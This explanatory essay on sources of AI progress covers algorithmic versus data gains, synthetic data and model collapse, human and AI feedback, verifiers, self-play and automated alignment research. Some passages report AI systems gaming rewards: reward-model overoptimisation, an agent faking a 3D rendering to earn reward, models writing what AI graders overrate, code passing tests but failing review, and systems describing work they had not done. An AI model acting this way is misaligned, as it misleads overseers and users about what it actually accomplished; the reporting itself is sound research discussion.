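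Ho adds that progress from better data may depend less on growing compute, and that better RL environments might be enough for an intelligence explosion. He doesn't know how far this could go, and the gains from better data could also depend on scale.

### What "algorithmic progress" includes

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining fell by a factor of three each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places many benchmarks on one scale, estimated a yearly decline of about a factor of six. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the compute needed to match abilities another model has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

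These figures differ partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Measure of ability | Treatment of better data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | Ten easy benchmarks | Measured separately |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2 times, at 10^23 operations | Prediction error | Taken from other studies |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | Prediction error | Counts only where it lowers the error |
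| Epoch AI, 2025 | About 6 times | Many benchmarks on one scale | Included but not separated |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | Combined capability scores | Included, along with post-training |

According to Byrnes, better training data only slightly improves how well a model predicts a fixed body of text. Well-chosen data can make a model much better at exam questions or coding while hardly changing its prediction error on ordinary web pages. Studies that use prediction error will therefore tend to miss the contribution of data, while studies that use benchmarks will show more of it.

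The 2024 estimate of threefold annual progress implies a gain of more than 700-fold over six years. Patel and Han reproduced a 15-fold gain, which is about 40% of that on a log scale. Their split between data and design applies only to the part they reproduced. They suggest that much of the rest comes from designs whose benefits depend on scale, and they didn't test longer contexts or better tokenizers.

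The 2024 estimate could also be too high. Ho concedes that his team assumed all developers had equally good software at any given time, and that relaxing that assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. He still guesses that software efficiency, including post-training, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times.

At a tenfold gain a year, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a millionfold gain, yet their designs are not that different. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data, and Ho thinks Millidge makes the best case for this view. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend enormous sums on it.

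Patel made a related argument in an earlier essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, noting that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but they can't copy its training settings or design details that way. He argues that if those secrets were driving progress, catching up should be harder. The argument is suggestive, but many good design ideas are public, as Patel and Han's own recipes show.

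In reply to Millidge, Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude synthetic data and models trained on another model's output, and still found very fast progress. He thinks better data and scale-dependent designs both matter, but isn't sure that either accounts for the full gain. Better data seems to him the more likely explanation for the gains in the year before his essay, when abilities improved without much growth in training compute.

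Another objection is that the categories overlap. In a discussion of Byrnes's essay, one reader argued that synthetic data should count as an algorithmic improvement, because a better algorithm produces it. A game-playing program that learns only by playing itself creates all its own data, but few people would call its success a data improvement. The same reader noted that RL tasks are useless without a method that can learn from them, so it makes little sense to ask which caused the gain.

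To judge how far progress depends on people, it is more useful to ask where the data came from than whether the gain came from data or model design. "Data progress" can include both expert demonstrations, which people have to supply, and games that a program plays against itself, which need no further human contribution.

### Kaplan's statement and the gains after pretraining

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

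This is probably compatible with Patel and Han's result, though it sounds like the opposite. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish made a similar point on the same day, contrasting better algorithms with more compute. If everything that isn't compute counts as algorithmic, that includes better data, which could even account for most of the gain. If Kaplan meant only learning methods, he disagrees with Millidge. The broad meaning seems more likely, but only because it is common among forecasters.

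Patel and Han also didn't study progress made after pretraining, which accounts for much of the recent improvement. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149.

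thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A 22-point rise with no real change in loss can't come from better web filtering. It came at least partly from RL, and the scores don't show how much the learning method and the practice tasks each contributed.

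Pretraining has since sped up again. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, attributes the steep fall in loss during 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation. That explanation doesn't separate better data from better model design either. OpenAI measures the loss on its own internal code, so the figures are also weak evidence of how well its models predict other kinds of writing.

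### Better filters and new human material

Most of the data collections in the experiment are selections from the same source, Common Crawl. People had already written the pages, and researchers found better ways to extract and choose them. The 12-fold gain from data therefore does not mean that progress needed 12 times as much help from people.

AI could plausibly do this work. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in pretraining data look like things automated researchers could find by trial and error. These systems could train small models on different selections of text, see which did best and repeat. One run of 10^25 operations uses as much compute as a million runs at the top of Patel and Han's range, so a laboratory could test thousands of filters with less than 1% of that compute. But the best filter for a small model may not be the best for a large one,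 as Patel and Han have reason to suspect.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Tülu 3, was more sceptical. In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), he argued that data research relies on exploring the data and building intuition, not on optimising a narrow score. While making Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of synthetic examples about following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning, which he calls a lucky find. But a system that can run far more experiments should make such finds more often, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up model improvement. Lambert's argument now seems a better reason to expect that some data work will be hard to automate than to expect no acceleration.

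Filtering has a limit that faster research can't remove. Patel and Han describe filtering as using up a finite stock, because once a developer has found the most useful text, sorting the same pages again can't keep producing similar gains. They don't estimate how close developers are to that point. They expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall if synthetic text can't take over, though they have no particular reason to think it can't.

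They didn't test the effect of new human material, such as expert demonstrations or text from sources outside the web. One comparison in the discussion of Byrnes's essay suggests that such material might help. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense benchmark. A reader took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, presumably thanks to Google's scanning. The books may explain the whole difference or very little of it, since DeepMind may also have tuned the model better. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the books.

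## Experiments that replace human writing with generated text

Once a developer has used the best text it can filter from the web, it can have a model write more. Some developers now generate trillions of tokens this way, although early experiments suggested that training on such text would ruin later models. The main difference is that developers keep the human text, which the early experiments discarded.

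### How a model loses rare cases

Suppose 1% of the documents in a collection mention a rare disease. A simple model learns how common each topic is and writes 100 new documents at those rates. The next model trains only on these 100 documents and writes another 100, and so on.

1. The chance that none of the first 100 documents mentions the disease is 0.99^100, or about 37%.
2. If none does, the second model puts the disease's frequency at zero and never writes about it. Neither does any later model.
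3. If exactly one does, the second model is where the first one started and runs the same 37% risk. If two or three do, it overestimates the frequency, and the disease is safer for a while.
4. The risk adds up. The disease has vanished in about 53% of cases after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

The disease's average share across many such chains stays at 1%, because a few chains come to mention it far too often. But a topic that has disappeared from a chain can't come back. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) notes that these loops also disproportionately harm how well models represent minority groups.

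A bigger sample protects common topics but not the rarest ones. A sample of 10,000 documents will almost certainly include a topic that appears in 1% of documents, but a topic that appears in one document out of 10,000 is as likely to be missed as the disease was in the smaller sample. In a real training set, facts that appear only a few times are most at risk of being lost.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this problem model collapse in 2023 and published the best-known account of it in 2024. According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), they found that models repeatedly trained on generated data lose the rare parts of the original distribution and drift towards a degenerate approximation of it.

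### Keeping the human text

In the example, each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested adding each generation's output to all the earlier data, including the original human data. The error then levelled off at a fairly low value instead of growing.

The reason is easiest to see when each model estimates a single average from equally large batches of data. Under replacement, every new batch adds its full sampling error, so after *k* generations the variance of the estimate is *k* times the original. Under accumulation, the *k*-th batch is only 1/*k* of the data and adds 1/*k*² of the original variance. The total variance is therefore the original multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

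| Generation | Variance if new data replaces old | Variance if data accumulates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (human data only) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| No limit | Grows for ever | 1.64 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to a broad range of statistical models. The error stays bounded even as the human share of the data shrinks towards zero, falling to 1% by generation 100. But the variance never drops below 1, so accumulation limits the damage but doesn't on its own make any model better than the first.

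*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports more pessimistic results, finding that collapse persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero, and that larger models can suffer more. However, it holds the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. That is a fair test of whether generated data is as good as human data, but a developer that has run out of human text needs to know whether adding generated data is better than adding nothing.

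Real developers also keep collecting some new human text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) models this case and derives how much weight the new data needs to prevent collapse. All of this theory uses models far simpler than a language model and mostly assumes that nobody selects or improves the generated data.

### Rewritten web pages and generated textbooks

The most common kind of synthetic pretraining text is a web page that a model has rewritten as clearer prose, questions and answers, a table or a tutorial. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) had plenty of human text and varied how much of it they used. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) and *Data-efficient pre-training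 by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shortage of human text.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Text | Best human share | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kang and colleagues | 100 million to 3 billion | Up to 200 billion tokens | About 70% | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster, with a third rewritten |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 21 billion tokens | 20% to 40% | Average score of 16.8, against 13.8 for the best human dataset |
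| Yu and Xiong | 400 million to 2 billion | 0.8 to 4 billion human tokens, plus rewrites | Not compared | Worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as repetition |
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 200 million human tokens, plus up to 3.7 billion generated | 10% to 25%, plus copies among the rewrites | Worth 1.5 to 1.8 times as much human text |

In Kang's experiments, training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on the originals. Training only on generated textbooks, which a model wrote from topics found on the web, did clearly worse than training on web text. In small training runs, the best share of textbooks in the training data was often below 5%. Kang's team interprets the textbook results as the pattern that research on model collapse predicts, and saw no such pattern for rewritten pages.

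The speed-up of 5 to 10 times probably overstates what a leading developer would gain. The human text was unfiltered Common Crawl, so part of the benefit may have come from cleaning up bad pages that a good filter would remove anyway.

The best share of human text differs between the first two studies, probably because they measured different things. Kang's team scored models on how well they predicted a wide range of human writing. Niklaus's team used benchmarks, many of them question-and-answer tests. Its best formats were maths problems, tables and lists of questions. Pages rewritten as tables raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered scores on everyday reasoning. A developer that mainly wants correct answers can therefore use more rewritten text than one that wants a model of how people write. Human text still helped with every format. Models trained only on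 tutorials averaged 12.3, and replacing half of the tutorials with ordinary web pages raised the average to 14.3.

Larger rewriters didn't help much. In the Niklaus experiments, a rewriter with 1 billion parameters was about as good as one with 27 billion, and Kang's team saw no gain from going beyond 8 billion. Variety in the rewritten text mattered more. One rewriter followed its instructions perfectly, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word. Another of the same size often left its solutions unfinished, but its writing varied more and it produced better training data.

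Rewritten text also helps more when it stays faithful to the source. Yu and Xiong used RL to train their rewriters, with rewards for writing well, sticking to the source and covering what the model had not yet learned. The resulting text closed 79% of the gap between training on repeated human text and training on fresh text. Without the reward for sticking to the source, it closed only 39%.

Their two larger models even beat models trained on fresh human text, but the detailed scores do not clearly show that rewriting created knowledge. The 2-billion-parameter model was ahead on a commonsense quiz, by 47% to 42%, but behind on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most natural continuation of a passage, by 54% to 56%. This is probably because many rewrites were questions with answers, which are good practice for quizzes.

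If these savings held at the frontier, they would only postpone a shortage of text. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, as they did before 2024, a 1.8-fold saving would delay it by about eight months and a 5.2-fold saving by just under two years. These figures are rough because the experiments used thousands of times less human text than a frontier model does.

### What developers of open models disclose

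The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the largest documented uses of generated text. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens from a collection of 20 trillion. Its data supplier, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web pages, 1 trillion in other languages and 0.8 trillion of code. If all of these tokens went into the collection, about 40% of it was synthetic. Niklaus and colleagues also mention 2 trillion rephrased tokens made for Nemotron-CC, a public dataset.

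Some developers tried rewritten text and preferred the original. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which Steerling-8B continued training on 10 billion tokens of real pages, question-and-answer versions of such pages, or both. The average scores were 44.0% with real pages, 44.1% with question-and-answer versions and 43.9% with both. The developers chose the real pages because they gave slightly better results on knowledge and mathematics. Rewriting seems to be most useful when human text is scarce or badly written, so a developer with enough good pages may gain very little from it.

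### Learning from a stronger model

Most rewriting experiments involve some distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. Kim's student had 200 million tokens of human text, but Llama 3.1 8B generated its extra material, and the Llama 3 models had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much. Anything the teacher added from its own training was human knowledge the student had not had access to.

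Kim and colleagues argue that distillation explains only part of the benefit. When they made the student five times larger, and so closer in size to its teacher, it gained more from the generated text, not less. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B got better at a factual task by training on its own rewrites. These are good reasons to think that seeing a fact in several wordings helps in itself, but neither result cleanly separates that effect from distillation.

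Distillation is very useful to a company that is behind, because the leading model's answers contain much of what it learned from costly experiments, expert demonstrations and practice tasks. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that developers increasingly use distillation to pretrain the best small models.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, review earlier work in which a teacher model's text was up to seven times as effective as real data, but the student's improvement soon levelled off near the teacher's own ability. An open model that catches up within months using very little human data of its own is therefore poor evidence that the frontier could advance the same way, because the leading model has no stronger model to copy. The open model also still depends on human data indirectly, through its teacher.

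A leader can use computing power to build a somewhat stronger teacher. In Kim's experiments, the best single model trained on the human text had a loss of 3.55, and averaging the predictions of many such models would lower the loss to an estimated 3.31 without new data. A leader can also use weaker teachers, as OpenAI did for Astra, though it hasn't disclosed how much their text helped.

### Improvement without a stronger teacher

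Generated data can carry new information from the human text behind it, from a stronger teacher model, or from an outside check. If a model writes ten proofs and a proof checker accepts one, knowing which proof passed adds information the model didn't have. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which the checked part of a generated dataset did much better than unchecked data, and in some cases better than the full human dataset. But *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds, in a simple statistical model, that filtering can make the next model better or worse depending on the check's bias and strictness.

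Yang's team removed the teacher and the check but kept the human text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same method, explains that self-improvement would be trivial if the model could learn from a better one. The team found pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. They trained a model to write one document in a pair from the other, then used it to write new documents based on the rest of the collection.

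One experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 200 billion tokens on 10 billion distinct human tokens and 75 billion generated ones. The model did better at question-answering than one trained only on repeats of the human text, and the improvement was 42% of what 20 times more human text would have brought. In a run five times larger, the improvement was 48% of that gain. Counting repeats, human text made up 62.5% of the training tokens in the smaller run and 87.5% in the larger one.

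This is the best evidence here that a leader could get more out of the text it already has, but it has two weak points. The share of the possible gain achieved in predicting held-out web text fell from about half in the smaller run to about a sixth in the larger one. Factual errors appeared in 8.7% of the documents generated for the larger run, compared with 1.8% of real ones.

Results are weaker when the generator has no document to work from. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) trained small models on text they had written without a prompt. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved for a while at mathematics and code, but some other models didn't, and coding scores sometimes fell sharply. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports gains of 2.0 to 2.8 points when one copy of GPT-2 wrote training text for another. The same amount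 of OpenWebText worked about as well, but OpenWebText imitates GPT-2's original training data, so GPT-2 probably had little left to learn from it.

### Training data with no human source

Some generated data contains no human writing. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used patterns from grids of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. Before ordinary pretraining, models with up to 3 billion parameters were trained to predict 164 million tokens of these patterns. They then learned human text up to 1.6 times faster. This initial training worked better than initial training on 1.6 billion tokens of human text.

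*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested similar warm-ups, mainly sequences of matching brackets, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters, the warm-up saved at least 21 billion tokens of later training. The gains came from warm-ups that made the model better at retrieving something from much earlier in a text. These gains collapsed when the later training contained no web text, so the warm-ups prepare a model to learn from human writing but do not replace it.

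Only *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removed human text from training altogether, though it used some human text and DNA data to choose the training settings. Two networks started with random weights. One wrote short computer programs, and the other learned to predict their output. The first earned a reward when a program's output taught the second something in line with what the second had recently been learning. After enough training, the second network could reverse a string or add numbers after seeing a few examples. It also got steadily better at predicting English, images and music, none of which it had trained on.

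The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and sequences from a hand-designed grammar were better preparation for text and code. Still, the result shows that some of what models learn from human writing isn't specific to it. The researchers express this by splitting the data term of the Chinchilla law in two:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*F*^β + *C*/*P*^γ

*P* is the supply of general patterns, such as copying and nesting, and *F* is the supply of facts about one particular world. Computing power can increase *P* without human help, but it can't increase *F*, because training on random programs would never reveal the capital of France. If the formula is right, a larger share of the remaining error will come from missing facts as developers get better at generating patterns, and new records of the world will become more valuable.

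## Experiments that replace human judgement with automatic checks and AI judges

More text can teach a model how people write, but not which of its answers people would choose. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used human judgements to supply that information. Their 2022 paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that people preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Developers have since tried to replace the human judges with AI judges and automatic checks. This has worked well where a program can tell whether an answer is right, but much less well where even experts struggle to agree.

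### From comparisons to a reward

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The reward model's score for each response, *r*, has to fit the contractors' choices under this formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If the scores are equal, people should prefer A half the time. A lead of one point means they should prefer A 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. During RL, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score, and the penalty grew as the model's responses became less like those it gave before RL. After this training, people preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. OpenAI got this result from fairly noisy judgements, as the contractors agreed with one another in only about 73% of comparisons.

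### Why a reward model wears out

The penalty matters because a reward model only approximates what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this approximation fails. Collecting human ratings throughout many training runs would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while the "true" score from the large one rose and then fell.

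The simplest kind of optimisation is to generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the true gain followed a simple curve:

true gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at *d* = α/β, beyond which the responses are worse than they would have been without optimisation. RL produced a similar rise and fall. Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the decline. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance.

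*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found the same effect with human readers. When a model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, readers judged that optimisation at first improved the summaries and then made them worse.

So a fixed set of comparisons can improve a model only so far. A developer can collect fresh comparisons on the improved model's answers, as Anthropic did roughly every week for an early assistant in 2022, but each round of training then takes at least as long as the raters need to compare the answers.

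### AI judges and written principles

An AI judge removes that wait. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method in *Constitutional AI*:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response.
2. It criticises its answer using a principle from a short written list, then rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
3. The new model writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one that fits a principle better.
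4. A reward model trains on these choices, and RL proceeds as before.

AI judgements replaced only the human comparisons about harm. People still wrote the 16 principles and tens of thousands of the prompts, and their comparisons taught the model to be helpful. Crowd workers found the model less harmful than one trained entirely on human comparisons. But AI feedback also stopped helping after a point. With too much training, the model became harsh or added the same stock reassurances to most answers.

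*RLAIF* (2023), by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, compared AI and human feedback more directly. They started from a model trained on human-written summaries. Readers preferred the model's new summaries to its earlier ones 71% of the time when it was trained further on AI feedback, and 73% of the time when it was trained further on human feedback.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 write answers, score them itself and train on the resulting preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% after the first round to 15.4% after the second and 20.4% after the third. The team stopped there, so the experiment doesn't show where the gains end. It also started from a few thousand human-written examples and ratings.

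Current judges are much stronger, but still unreliable on difficult work. Inc. Russia describes a test at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine AI systems tackled 15 open scientific problems set by specialists from American national laboratories. GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 resulting papers. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research in every case, but agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality in only about two thirds of cases. Astra was also one of the nine competitors and came first, though it was not a lenient judge. It failed 114 of the papers on research integrity, mostly for describing work that the systems had not done.

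A judge's random mistakes tend to average out over thousands of comparisons. Consistent mistakes are worse, because RL trains the model to produce whatever the judge overrates. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression, not an experiment, but over-optimisation against AI judges would produce this pattern.

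### Verifiers for mathematics and code

When a task has a right answer, a verifier can check the model's work without relying on anyone's taste. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the clearest public demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a pretrained model and rewarded it only for correct answers and the right format, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. People had still supplied the pretraining text, the problems and the answers.

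DeepSeek's algorithm makes a group of attempts at each problem and compares every attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The table shows how often a group of 16 attempts is useful:

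| Success rate on the problem | Chance that 16 attempts include both a success and a failure |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 15% |

The top row quantifies Patel's point that RL needs a model with some chance of success. The bottom row shows why a model stops learning from a fixed set of problems as it masters them, so someone has to provide harder ones.

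Even with suitable problems, the gains level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 processor-hours on such runs and fitted an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the starting success rate, *A* the ceiling, *C* the compute spent on RL and *C*ₘ the amount that brings half of the possible gain. *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as much compute as reaching half of it. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, and others only helped the model approach it faster. Larger models had higher ceilings, so levelling off in one run doesn't mean RL as a whole has stopped working.

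Researchers disagree over whether RL teaches models new skills or makes existing ones more dependable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but that the base models solved more problems when each had a hundred or more. Interconnects similarly argued that year that RL suited subjects the model had already seen in pretraining. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a small model for longer on a wider mix of tasks, and the model then solved some that its base model never had. What RL can teach therefore seems to depend partly on how long and varied the training is.

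Models can also earn the reward without doing the task. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the Center for AI Safety has seen an agent use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. The center estimates that the probability of cheating ranges from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. This range suggests that developers can reduce cheating once they notice it.

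### Models that set their own tasks

If problems run out, a model might write new ones. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model both set and solve small programming puzzles. The model wrote a program, and the puzzle was to predict its output, find an input that gave a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples. A Python interpreter checked the answers. The model received a higher reward for setting puzzles it rarely solved, but none for those it always or never solved, which kept the difficulty near the limit of its ability.

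In *R-Zero* (2025), by Huang, Yu and colleagues, a "challenger" model wrote mathematics problems for a "solver" model, and the solver's most common answer counted as correct, with no interpreter to check it. The challenger received the highest reward when the solver gave that answer in half of its attempts. Self-play SWE-RL, a later system from Meta, used real software. One copy of a model planted bugs, another repaired them, and tests checked their work.

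| System | Gain | What people supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero, 7 billion parameters | 10.2 points, averaged over coding and mathematics tests | Base model, interpreter, one trivial example program |
| R-Zero, 4 billion parameters | 6.5 points on mathematics after three rounds | Base model, choice of mathematics as the subject |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified | Base model, working software projects |

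Most of R-Zero's gain came in the first round, which added 5.5 points. The next two added 0.4 and 0.6. As the problems got harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, so the solver was increasingly training on its own mistakes. Absolute Zero checks answers with a code interpreter, which doesn't get less accurate as the puzzles get harder, so systems like it have a better chance of improving for longer. Absolute Zero also gained more with larger models, 13.2 points at 14 billion parameters compared with 5.7 at 3 billion.

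*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) added a small set of human examples to R-Zero's method and gained another three points on mathematics. Its results matched a model trained on 20 times more human data. Self-play can therefore reduce the amount of human data a developer needs, at least in small models on subjects with clear answers. People still chose those subjects, and the base models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about them.

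### Code that passes the tests and fails the review

A verifier is useful only to the extent that its results match what people want. Reed's figure that maintainers would reject about half of the AI code that passes automatic tests comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pieces of code by AI models, without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

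The figure of one half allows for the reviewers' inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score. On this scale, the automatic grader's scores were still about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers'. Some of the rejected code broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem, while some was only badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

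The models had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after comments. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the faults and doesn't regard the gap as a basic limit on what models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the grader's, which was weak evidence that the gap was growing, but this depended on which models METR included.

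Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject other solutions that work equally well. METR found only one such case among 27 problems. For training, accepting bad code is probably the more serious error, since the model is rewarded for writing it.

### Judging research proposals

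Human judgement is harder to replace for research proposals than for software, because proposals have no equivalent of software tests. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They then gave 19 models 92 pairs of these proposals and asked which proposal in each pair the experts preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

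Even 60% may overstate the models' skill. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will typically score within about 5 points of 50%, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real skill. No other model gained from longer reasoning both when it compared two proposals and when it scored them one at a time.

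Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. They also found that models overrated proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Developers could probably correct these weaknesses through training.

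The human judgements were not very reliable either. At first, the experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs and the researchers kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. The 77% figure applies to pairs of proposals where one expert also saw a large difference in quality. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Their preferences may be a poor guide to which research would have succeeded, so a model that disagreed with them wasn't necessarily wrong. But buying more human ratings of this quality would not give a developer a good reward model.

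### Automated researchers with a score to improve

AI does much better at safety research when it has a score to aim for. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in data. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on several safety benchmarks and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

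The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. For each of the ten problems, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents revised theirs repeatedly, and the winning score was the highest of about 150 noisy results.

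A second comparison better tests whether the agents needed people. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no difference. It mattered more that people chose the ten problems and the benchmarks, and methods tuned to a single benchmark didn't generalise. The agents also relied on published research. In a test on flattery, removing their literature review cut the share of the gap they closed from 29% to 21%, though each figure comes from one run.

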